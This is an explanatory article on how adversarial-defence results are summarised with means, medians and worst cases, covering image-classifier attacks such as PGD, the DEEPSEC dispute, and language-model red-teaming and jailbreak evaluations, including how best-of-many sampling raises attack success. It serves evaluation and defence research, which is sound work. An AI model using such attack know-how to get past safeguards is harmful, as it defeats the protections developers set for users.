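# Means, Medians and Worst Cases: Summarising How Well Adversarial Defences Hold Up Across Attacks, Datasets and Model Architectures

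## What a table of defence results contains

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail, for instance by mislabelling a photograph or revealing what its training data looked like. A defence is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to stop such attacks from succeeding. Researchers who propose a defence often test it against several attacks, on several datasets and with several model designs. This produces far more scores than a reader can keep in mind, so they summarise them with a mean, a median or both. The mean and median can rank defences differently, and neither is much use unless the reader knows what the individual scores measure and who influenced how they were produced.

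### One attack on one classifier

The standard test case is an image classifier, a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has ten labels, including deer and horse. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a deer, and an attacker then changes the pixels' colour values so slightly that a person still sees the same deer, but the classifier labels it "horse". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "adversarial example" for an input built specifically to cause an error.

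The attacker searches for the right pixel changes. Anyone who can read the model's parameters can calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change makes the correct answer less likely. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and steps again, moving the picture back within the permitted distance from the original whenever a step exceeds it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and many other attacks are related to it. In adversarial training, a common defence, the developer uses the same procedure to make altered pictures during training and teaches the model to label them correctly.

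The threat model sets the rules by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to label it harmless. The attacker may know everything about the model, which researchers call the white-box case, or may be able to do little more than send it inputs and read its answers, a black-box case. A common limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images lets each colour value move by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some limit is necessary, because without one an attacker could replace a picture of a deer with one of a horse. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim to have defended something is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

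### Two scores that point in opposite directions

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of image defences, define the ideal version of it, in which an input counts only if the model gives the right label for every permitted change. Take *n* test inputs *xᵢ* with right labels *yᵢ*, a model *f*, and a set Δ of permitted changes δ. Then

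robust accuracy = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ *f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ* ]

where the square bracket contributes 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. There is a minimum on the inside and a mean on the outside, so even this most basic score takes the worst case over changes and the average over inputs.

Finding that minimum exactly is intractable in general, so testers instead run attacks, which find some of the harmful changes and miss others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure for those test inputs, as Croce and colleagues stress. The gap between the two depends largely on whether the tester tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues see little value in an evaluation without one, because the default settings of existing attacks come from trials against older defences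 and may well fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength.

The other common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals the attacker achieves. It is sometimes 100% minus robust accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts only when the model classified the original input correctly. An appendix to *RobustBench* (2020) gives enough detail on four defended models to show how much this choice affects the score. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

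| Dataset | Architecture | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success, all inputs | Attack success, inputs first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 89.48% | 62.82% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | total (Euclidean) length 0.5 | 91.79% | 78.80% | 21.2% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 60.38% | 28.84% | 71.2% | 52.2% |
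| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4/255 per colour value | 52.92% | 25.31% | 74.7% | 52.2% |

If the attack success rate is calculated over all inputs, it is 100% minus the robust accuracy. If it is calculated only over inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, it is the drop from clean to robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. For the ImageNet model, the first convention gives 74.7% and the second 52.2%. Under the second convention, the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models have the same success rate, although their robust accuracies differ by three and a half points. Converting between the two success rates requires the clean accuracy.

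A higher robust accuracy is better for the defender, and a higher attack success rate is worse. The worst result is therefore the minimum in a column of robust accuracies but the maximum in a column of success rates, where taking the minimum out of habit would report the attacker's least successful attempt. Subtracting every score from 100 converts one measure to the other. The new mean is 100 minus the old mean, and the same holds for the median, but the lowest score becomes the highest and the highest becomes the lowest.

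### From one score to a whole table

Each cell of a results table gives the robust accuracy of one defence against one attack, on one dataset and with one architecture (the layout of a network's layers). The dataset and architecture together make up a setting. Testing the same defence against a second attack adds a cell in the same setting, but changing the dataset or architecture creates a new setting, where the tester has to run all the attacks again. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of defences, attacks, datasets and architectures.

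*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) shows how large such a table can get. It studies model-inversion attacks, which use a trained classifier to reconstruct images resembling its training data, such as the faces of the people it learned to recognise. Besides its own defence, the paper covers seven existing defences, three attacks, three architectures and three datasets. Pairing each architecture with each dataset gives nine settings, or 27 combinations of attack and setting, so the seven existing defences have 189 possible cells on any one measure. The paper uses four measures of privacy and four of robustness to altered images, though the robustness measures don't depend on the inversion attack.

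The study's full tables of inversion results cover only 18 of the 27 combinations. The one dataset of dog photographs, for example, appears with a single attack and only two of the architectures. Such gaps are understandable because each extra combination takes computing time, but they mean that an average "over all attacks and settings" includes only the combinations that somebody ran. Averaging across different measures would be meaningless, because a lower value is better for some and a higher value is better for others. Torp and colleagues mark this with an arrow beside each column heading, pointing down for the rate at which a separate classifier recognises the reconstructed person and up for the distance between the reconstruction and the nearest real photograph.

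### What each number has already averaged

Even a single cell summarises results over many test inputs. In the inversion study, one cell can rest on as many as 26,500 reconstructed pictures, 50 for each of 530 people. For ImageNet, *RobustBench* uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 images, because attacking the full set would take too much computation. When each outcome is simply right or wrong, the summary has to be a mean. The median is "right" whenever the model gets more than half the inputs right, so it would be the same for models with 51% and 99% robust accuracy. The median is useful at this level only when each input yields a quantity, such as the distance an attacker must move a picture before its label flips. For attacks without a fixed limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend either the mean or the median of that distance.

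Confidence intervals narrow as the number of inputs grows. The 95% intervals that Torp and colleagues give for their recognition rates extend at most about 0.6 percentage points either side with 26,500 pictures, and about 1.6 with 3,750. These intervals show how much the rates might vary with other pictures from the same model, but not how much they might vary with another model trained in the same way.

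A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, it can determine the network's starting values and the order in which it meets the data, so two runs with identical instructions but different seeds produce different models. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five training runs of one defence, tested with PGD on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer pictures than others. The robust accuracies were 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%. The mean is their sum, 111.56, divided by five, or 22.31%. The median is the middle score when they are sorted (22.12, 22.23, 22.27, 22.42, 22.52), or 22.27%. With an even number of scores, the median is the average of the middle two. The mean and median are close in this case because all five scores lie within 0.4 points of one another.

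Other experiments find similarly small spreads between seeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that alter only a few pixels. In its experiments, four training methods averaged between 61.2% and 65.5% robust accuracy over three seeds each, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured how much a picture of a handwritten digit must change before a network labels it differently. That amount varied less for one picture across five training seeds than it did across different pictures under one seed.

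The training seed can change a certified robustness score substantially. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best seed and the worst. Certified robustness counts only the inputs for which a mathematical proof rules out any harmful change within the limit. For comparison, the paper cites earlier work on ordinary ImageNet accuracy, where 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. Most defence tables report scores under attack, which are a different quantity, so the certified figures don't apply to them. Still, consistent results from three or five runs of one training method are weak evidence that another method will be as consistent, and a table cell based on a single run can't show how much the score varies with the seed.

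Attacks have seeds too, because many of them start from a random point. The resulting variation is usually tiny when the attack is thorough. *RobustBench* repeated its standard evaluation with four seeds on each of the four models in the table above, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy stayed below 0.02 points. If a paper reports an average "over seeds" without saying whether it retrained the model or only reran the attack, a small spread may not show that the defence is stable across training runs.

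The last two levels, averaging over attacks within a setting and averaging over settings, are visible in the table itself, though some of the averaging or combining may still be hidden. AutoAttack, the standard evaluation in *RobustBench*, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that withstood the earlier ones, so a column headed "AutoAttack" has already merged four attacks into one score.

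### Who chooses what

All these averages are calculated the same way, but different people control what goes into them. The attacker chooses the attack and need not use each of five methods a fifth of the time, so a worst case is usually a more suitable summary across attacks than an average. Whoever deploys the model chooses the architecture and the kind of data. If a company runs a ResNet-18 on photographs of faces, an attacker under the usual threat model can't change either. Normally, nobody chooses the test inputs. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that the attacker alters whichever picture turns up, though an attacker who could also choose the picture would do better than the average suggests.

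Neither attacker nor defender knows beforehand which seed will turn out well, but both can try more than one. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose makers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but for which AutoAttack found 18.50%. One of AutoAttack's components starts from a single random point. When Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 starting points and counted any success, the figure fell to 7.40%. If an attacker can retry and keep the best result, an average over starting points understates the threat.

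A deployer can also train ten models from different seeds and keep the one with the best score, but its advantage may not carry over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured the correlation between seeds' results on one set of test inputs and their results on another, and found it was 96.3% in one case but only 45.5% in another.

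## Deciding what the summary should answer

Suppose a defence has robust accuracies of 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 10% against five attacks in one setting. The median is 60%, the mean is 52% and the lowest score is 10%. All three are correct, but a buyer might install the defence after seeing only the median and probably wouldn't after seeing only the lowest score. Which to report depends on what the reader wants to know, and mostly on how the reader expects attackers to behave.

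### Three questions for one row of scores

A reader may want to know how the defence does in a typical tested combination of attack and setting. A researcher surveying a field might ask this to see whether a family of methods tends to work at all, and so might a developer choosing a default for software that strangers will run on models the developer has never seen. The median suits both of them. In the example, the defence kept at least 60% robust accuracy against three attacks out of five, and the 10% result could have been 0% or 59% without changing the median. Anyone who relies on the median is assuming that no opponent is free to choose among the attacks. The median also depends on which attacks were selected for testing. If three of the five are near copies, the "typical" attack is likely to be one of them.

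A company whose spam filter meets thousands of automated attacks a day will care more about how much harm to expect, and so will its insurer. Suppose the company's records show that attack *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all attempts, with the shares adding up to 1, and that the defence has robust accuracy *sᵢ* against it. Then

expected robust accuracy = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *sᵢ*

which is a weighted mean. If each success of attack *i* costs the company *cᵢ*, the expected loss per attempt is Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *cᵢ* · (1 − *sᵢ*). Both sums work equally well when *i* runs over combinations of attack and setting.

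The weighted mean depends heavily on each attack's share of attempts. If the fifth attack in the example accounts for one attempt in 50 and the other four split the rest equally, the weighted mean is about 61%. If the fifth attack accounts for half of all attempts, it is about 36%. The plain mean of 52% is the expected robust accuracy if each attack makes up exactly a fifth of attempts, which is unlikely.

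The calculation also assumes that the shares stay fixed. This is reasonable for attackers who run the same tool on every target and never check the results, but much less so for attackers who notice which attempts succeed. They will increasingly use the fifth attack, which will move the weighted mean towards 10%. Shares of settings are safer to use, since the attacker doesn't normally choose the setting.

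A bank or a company that makes malware detectors has to plan for an attacker who will keep trying until something works. The relevant figure for them is the worst case over attacks, which is 10% in the example. The weighted mean equals this figure when attackers put all their effort into the strongest attack. Using the worst case assumes that the attacker knows which attack is strongest, or can find out by trying them, and has the resources to run it. The figure covers only attacks that have been tested, so the true worst case may be lower.

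Adding weak attacks to the test can raise the mean and median but not the lowest score. If the tester in the example adds five weak attacks, each leaving 90% robust accuracy, the mean rises from 52% to 71% and the median from 60% to 80%, while the lowest score stays at 10%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note about a software library of standard attacks, warns that if a table lists many attacks but never gives the result of choosing the strongest, readers may think a defence is good because it does well against several of them. Carlini and colleagues likewise see no use in finding that defence A holds up better against attack X and defence B against attack Y. Comparing the two defences under the strongest attacks on each shows which is stronger, as long as both face the same threat model.

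A summary that reports a "worst case" should also say what it is the worst case over. The worst case over attacks is still an average over test inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. The paper compares this with research on membership privacy, which studies whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Early studies reported average success rates and underestimated the risk. Later ones looked for the unusual records that an attacker could identify with high confidence.

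### The DEEPSEC dispute

Researchers argued publicly about this choice in 2019. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), presented that May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, introduced a software platform for comparing attacks and defences on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. One of its tables gives the accuracy of each defended model under many attacks, together with an average for each defence, and marks the highest average in bold. On CIFAR-10, NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the highest average.

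Carlini (2019) thought this was the wrong winner. He argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* that worst-case analysis separates security from ordinary fault tolerance, so a defence is only as good as its result against the most effective attack on it. Earlier attacks had shown that NAT was less accurate than the PGD-based adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, however the change to the input was limited.

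The averages also mixed threat models. Some of the attacks limit the largest change to any one colour value, some limit the total Euclidean length of the change, and some limit how many pixels change. Carlini described the attacker for whom a reported "60% robustness" would be literally true. This attacker picks a threat model at random, choosing the limit on the largest change 50% of the time, the limit on length 45% of the time and the limit on the number of pixels 5% of the time. The attacker then picks at random one of the attacks studied under that threat model, and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this. In an unweighted mean, the chance of picking each threat model depends on how many of the results in the table use it. If the platform's developers had added a few more attacks that limit the number of pixels, they would have changed the imaginary attacker without learning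 anything about real ones.

### Problems that no summary could fix

Replacing the average with the minimum would have answered Carlini's objection if the scores in the table had been sound, but his other objections apply to the scores themselves.

The most serious problem was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defended models directly. As Ling and colleagues describe it, the user first makes altered pictures that target an undefended model, then shows them to each defended model. This tests whether attacks transfer from one model to another. In a thread on the project's GitHub page, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared it to designing a computer that stores the bytes of a number in a new order. All existing malware would fail on such a machine, but only because nobody had rewritten the malware yet.

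The platform's developers replied that their paper had stated this limit. It considers an attacker who knows everything about the original model but doesn't know about any defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever designs it, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. This is true of every test that relies on running attacks, but some of these tests are still more informative than others. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound from transferred pictures can be far too high. According to Carlini, most of the defences in the study had 0% robustness against the best attacks then known, yet the paper called them "more or less" effective. He asked the developers to write "transfer-only" wherever they drew a general conclusion. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that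 existing defences work in the white-box case.

Some of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, while PGD takes many small ones. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on MNIST when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3. Carlini's new implementation succeeded 66% of the time on the same model with the same limit. For another attack, JSMA, DEEPSEC reported 76%, while the official CleverHans version reached 95%. DEEPSEC's figure for PGD was 82.4%, although earlier work had reported 100%.

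The paper gave no error bars, so Carlini ran the platform's own FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Chance can't explain the gap between the two implementations, because 66% is nearly five standard deviations above that average. It could explain many of the smaller gaps in the paper's tables, though. If two attacks are equally strong and both vary this much, single runs of them will differ by ten points or more about 30% of the time.

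The easiest fault to miss is that the success rates for different attacks were measured on different sets of pictures. LLC is a one-step attack, and ILLC is a stronger version that repeats the step. Against a model trained with PGD, LLC appeared to succeed 38.8% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. As Carlini explained in another thread, *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), DEEPSEC tested defended models only on altered pictures that had already fooled the undefended one. Out of 1,000 pictures, 134 met this condition for LLC and all 1,000 did for ILLC. LLC's 38.8% is therefore only 52 pictures, while ILLC's 16.3% is 163. Nobody reported how the defended model did on LLC's other 866 pictures.

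The authors replied that readers shouldn't treat these figures as attack success rates. The table shows how well a defence handles adversarial images that had already succeeded as attacks, while a different table compares the attacks and puts ILLC ahead. Carlini agreed with this reading but expected people to misread the table anyway. An average over such a row would give equal weight to an accuracy measured on a small, unusual set of 134 images and one measured on the full 1,000.

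Carlini also found faults in the defences. DEEPSEC's version of PGD-based training mixed in unaltered pictures, used a smaller network than the method calls for and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini thought this might be why the weaker form of adversarial training came out ahead. Elsewhere, attacks on an MNIST model did worse when they could change each pixel by up to 0.6 than when the limit was 0.2. This result can't reflect the model's true robustness, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, and a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

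Taking the minimum of each column would have been better than the mean, but it would still have been only the strongest result among badly implemented attacks that didn't target the defences. The project's public page has no correction or reply to the critique, but the authors' side of the argument is in the GitHub threads.

### The case for an average

The authors defended averaging in a third thread, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They accepted that security in the strict sense is a worst-case guarantee, but said that in practice people also care about relative, or "statistical", security. Windows 10, for example, is safer for its users than Windows XP, even though a capable attacker can break into either. They wanted to capture overall differences like this, such as a tendency for defences that retrain the model to do better than others. They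 also pointed out that Madry and colleagues' model is strong only within the limit it was trained for, so an attacker who exceeds that limit can beat it too.

There is a good argument for not judging a defence by its worst case alone. Most people who run software never face a determined expert, only automated attacks that somebody else wrote. A defence that stops nine out of ten of those has real value even if the tenth always gets through. The minimum also can't rank defences that all score zero against the strongest attack, although some may stop many more ordinary attacks than others. *Bayes Security*, which proposes a way to measure privacy risk, notes that designers like worst-case metrics for their strong guarantees, but that providing this protection greatly reduces system performance. Its own measure still uses a worst case, for the two most vulnerable secrets.

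The Windows comparison is about expected loss, which needs to reflect how often each attack occurs. Whether Windows 10 users suffer fewer break-ins depends on the attacks criminals actually use and how often they use each one, but DEEPSEC's averages reflect which attack algorithms its developers chose to implement. The two are unlikely to have much in common, and DEEPSEC gave no reason to think they do. Carlini replied that perfect security doesn't exist but that worst-case accuracy still allows comparison. The defences did not all tie at zero. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value limited to a change of 0.031 (about 8/255), the model of Madry and colleagues kept roughly 45% accuracy, and another defence, PixelDefend, kept 9%.

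An average over attacks is therefore defensible when the tester has evidence, such as a company's logs, of how often each attack occurs, runs each attack as real attackers would, and expects them not to adapt. For attackers who only reuse existing tools, even transferred pictures could be a fair test. DEEPSEC would have needed to state that it assumed such attackers and to weight its results accordingly.

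### Estimates and estimands

The LLC and ILLC figures went wrong because two numbers with the same name measured different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is common in tests of language models. They study red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something its developer forbids, and ask when one attack success rate can be compared with another.

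They begin with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The new treatment had the higher survival rate in the trial, but calling it better is a claim about future patients, whom the trial can only represent. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate of the rate doctors would see if they gave the treatment to the whole population of patients, which is called the estimand. Calling the treatment better also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to care about, rather than side effects or cost.

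Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the estimands themselves would support the conclusion. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each number accurately measures its estimand. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, because an estimate can be very precise and still measure the wrong quantity.

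DEEPSEC had problems both in choosing what to estimate and in measuring it. A rate over 134 pictures selected by one attack is not comparable, as an estimand, to a rate over 1,000 selected by another. The FGSM figure of 30.4% had a good estimand, the success rate of FGSM on that model, but faulty code made the measurement inaccurate.

Test items can also make a measurement invalid. One large comparison of attacks on language models used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. With no attack, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in the political activities category and judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. So a high success rate in that category is weak evidence that the model is unsafe. The program or person judging whether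 an attack succeeded can introduce errors too.

For image classifiers, the limit on how much an image may be changed defines what an attacker may do, but attacks on language models often have no such limit. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) observes that researchers often let the attacker of a language model write anything, or even retrain the model, and that people increasingly devise the attacks by hand. The worst case over attacks is then hard to determine, because it depends on who is attacking and for how long.

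Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more explicit threat model, in which the tester states what counts as success, what mix of goals attackers have, and under what conditions they work, including their resources and information. The definition of success also has to be sensible. Defining it as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise and easy to measure but would have nothing to do with safety.

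### One response against the best of 392

The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much the conditions can matter. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues compared an established attack method with their own on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open language model from Meta. For the established method, they generated one response per goal and checked whether it succeeded. For their own, they generated 392 responses per goal, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and checked that. They reported success rates of 0.31 for the established method and 0.89 for their own, and concluded that theirs was more effective. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the second procedure comes close to counting a goal as achieved if any of the 392 responses succeeds.

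The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at some goal succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two in a row fail is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that all of *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. Whenever they don't all fail, at least one succeeds, so

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

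If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance that all *K* = 392 attempts fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of about 0.98. This probability passes one half at 69 attempts.

By the same formula, a method that succeeded on just 0.56% of single attempts, for every goal, would reach 0.89 over 392 attempts. We therefore can't tell from the two published rates which method is better, because a method with a far lower success rate per response could have produced the higher figure. The new method in the study may not have been that weak. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts as well.

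With more than one goal, the average of *p* isn't enough to work out how many goals the attacker will achieve. Suppose an attacker makes 49 attempts at each of ten goals. If attempts at two of the goals always succeed and attempts at the other eight always fail, the average chance per attempt is 0.2 and the attacker achieves exactly two goals. If every goal instead has a 0.2 chance per attempt, the average is the same, but the attacker will almost certainly achieve all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with 100 goals. Under most of the sampling settings they tried, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose under settings that spread the successes over more goals.

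Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a request succeeds without any attack method. The comparison that used 160 requests had reported a success rate of 0.31 for unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 responses to each request and counted it as a success if any one of them succeeded, the rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier comparison scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The judges in the two studies weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a method that gets 50 attempts per goal ought to beat 50 plain repetitions to be considered effective.

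Repeated attempts matter for image defences too. When Croce and colleagues ran an attack from 30 random starting points, they were estimating the best result of 30 attempts on each picture rather than the result of one.

The right number of attempts, *K*, depends on how many an attacker can make. If a service allows unlimited attempts, the rate for a large *K* is the relevant one. If it reliably locks an account after five failures and attackers can't easily open another, *K* is 5, and a chance of 0.01 per attempt grows only to about 0.05. The formula overstates the danger if the attempts aren't independent, for example because the model tends to give nearly the same response every time.

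### Writing the estimand before choosing the summary

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing down the estimand before calculating anything. For a defence of image classifiers, it might be the robust accuracy that a company should expect on its own kind of photographs if attackers know the model's parameters, may change each colour value by up to 8/255, and use whichever attack works best. The summary should then take the worst case over attacks, since attackers choose the best one. It should average over the company's settings, weighted by how much the company uses each, because the estimand is the accuracy the company should expect. It should also leave out results from other threat models, because the estimand specifies the limit on colour changes.

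For a survey, the estimand might be the median robust accuracy over all pairings of three named datasets with four named architectures, each under its strongest tested attack. This is a more modest quantity, and the tester can calculate it directly from the table. A claim about datasets and architectures in general is harder to defend. A clinical trial supports conclusions about other patients when its participants resemble them, but researchers usually test defences on the same datasets as everyone else, and these may not resemble the data that a particular company uses.

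## What means and medians do to the same results

Even after a tester has written down the estimand, the choice of summary can change which defence ranks first in the same table. The invented scores below are robust accuracies (%) for two defences, each tested against three attacks in three settings.

| Attack | Defence A (settings 1, 2, 3) | Defence B (settings 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack one | 80, 78, 76 | 60, 58, 56 |
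| Weak attack two | 74, 72, 70 | 57, 55, 53 |
| Strong attack | 5, 4, 3 | 50, 48, 46 |

Defence A's nine scores add up to 462, for a mean of 51.3%. Defence B's add up to 483, for a mean of 53.7%. In order, A's scores are 3, 4, 5, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80, so its median is 72%. B's are 46, 48, 50, 53, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 60, so its median is 55%. B's mean is 2.3 points higher than A's, but its median is 17 points lower.

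B is the better choice if the attacker is expected to use the strong attack, against which it averages 48% robust accuracy, compared with 4% for A. B also has the higher mean across all the attacks, but only slightly. In a mean, a point gained in one cell cancels a point lost in another, so A's high scores against the weak attacks almost make up for its low scores against the strong one. If each of A's six scores against the weak attacks were four points higher, A would have the higher mean, even though the strong attack would still succeed against it just as often.

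Studies report both figures because each has a weakness that the other lacks. The mean uses the size of every score, but a few extreme cells can pull it to a value that represents none of the scores. A never scored between 5% and 70%, yet its mean is 51.3%. The median of an odd number of scores is always one of the actual scores, and a few extreme cells barely affect it, but it doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are.

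Reporting both the mean and the median also helps the reader spot uneven scores. A's median is 20.7 points above its mean, which suggests that some scores are far below the rest, while B's median and mean are only 1.3 points apart. A small gap is weaker evidence, because the scores can still vary widely. For example, a defence with three scores of 5%, three of 50% and three of 95% has a mean and a median of 50%.

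### How many scores it takes to move a summary

Statisticians measure resistance to extreme values by the breakdown point, the smallest share of scores that would have to be replaced to move the summary arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is effectively 0%, because replacing a single score can move it any distance, however many scores there are. The median's is 50%. With nine scores, changing any four leaves the median within the range of the other five, but changing five can move it anywhere.

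The mean's low breakdown point matters less for robust accuracy than for most other quantities, because robust accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%. Changing one cell out of nine can move the mean by at most 100/9, or about 11 points, and changing one out of 27 can move it by less than four. A single extreme value can dominate a mean only when the scores have no upper limit, as with points in a video game or the number of measurements an attacker needs to break into a device.

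Summaries that resist extreme values, such as the median, are most useful when those values are mistakes. If a nurse types a patient's temperature as 370 instead of 37.0, the ward's median temperature hardly changes. In a table of attack results, the extreme values often come from the attacks that work, and they hardly change the median either.

The protection also depends on most of the scores being sound, and attacks don't always produce sound ones. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as by making a simulated robot run. An attacker can mislead the agent by slightly altering what it observes. The strongest such attackers are trained networks, and their strength depends on hyperparameters, the settings the tester picks before training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization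 via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the hyperparameters that produce the strongest attackers against one agent are often ineffective against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, while earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200.

If more than half of a population like this is badly tuned for the agent being tested, the median over attackers measures how well the agent resists badly tuned attacks. The few dangerous attackers are then outliers, and the median's high breakdown point keeps them from affecting the result. They would at least affect the mean, though each of the 2,328 attackers has very little weight in it.

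The median's resistance to outliers can still help when a cell is faulty, for example because a training run crashed and left a model that gets everything wrong. But faulty attacks usually make a defence look better than it is, as many of those in DEEPSEC did. If most of the attacks in a table have faults like that, the median will be too high as well.

### A lower mean with a higher median

Robustness studies from 2026 combine summary statistics in several ways. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses a mean for the overall result and medians for the separate attacks. The study tested defences that stand between a user and a language model, on 33 models under 23 conditions: 22 attacks and the same harmful requests with no attack. Another language model scored each answer from 0, a complete refusal, to 10, full compliance with the harmful request. Each defence has about 850,000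 scored answers. In the table, lower scores are safer, and the last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Defence | Mean score | Answers scoring 0–2 | Answers scoring 8–10 | Answers scoring 3–7 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 6.1% | 49.8% | 44.1% | 7 or lower |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 40.2% | 52.7% | 7.1% | 8 or higher |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 31.9% | 54.8% | 13.3% | 8 or higher |
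| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 50.1% | 26.9% | 23.0% | 2 |

RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization both lowered the mean and raised the median, so they made the models safer by the mean but more dangerous by the median. The mean fell because far more answers became refusals. The median rose because the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 also grew, by three percentage points in one case and five in the other, which was just enough to take it past one half.

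The median can jump like this whenever the scores form two clusters of similar size. The median of 2 for AlcaTRAz, the study's own defence, is just as fragile, because only 50.1% of answers scored 2 or less. If two answers in a thousand had scored 3 or more instead, the median would have moved out of the refusal range. More than a quarter of the answers still scored 8 or higher, which Reš and colleagues point out, and they recommend the defence only as one layer among several. For anyone worried about severe answers, the share scoring 8 to 10 is more informative than the mean or the median.

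Reš and colleagues also explain why they report results by attack. With no defence, some attacks had a median score of 4 or less and others a median of 10, so a pooled success rate depends on which attacks the benchmark includes as well as on how good the defence is. The defence lowered the median in 21 of the 23 conditions, typically by three points and in one case from 9 to 2. One attack still had a median of 8. Each median is taken across models and requests, which the attacker may not be able to choose, and reporting the attacks separately lets readers find the worst one. However, all the attacks were fixed in advance, and none was adapted to the defence.

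Another advantage of the median on a scale like this one is that it uses only the order of the scores. The mean treats a fall from 10 to 8 as equal to a fall from 2 to 0, although the first is the difference between a complete harmful answer and a nearly complete one, and the second between a barely relevant answer and none. This advantage doesn't apply to robust accuracy, where every percentage point stands for the same number of test inputs.

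*TamperBench* (2026) tests how well 21 open-weight language models keep refusing harmful requests after somebody has tampered with them. It uses the highest harmfulness score over all attacks to capture the greatest risk, and the average over malicious attacks to reflect how much searching an attacker might have to do to find one that works. This is a better reason to report an average than the usual appeal to typical performance. In the invented table, an attacker who tried the three attacks on defence A in random order would reach the strong one on the second try, on average. This can't be worked out from the median of 72% or from the lowest score alone.

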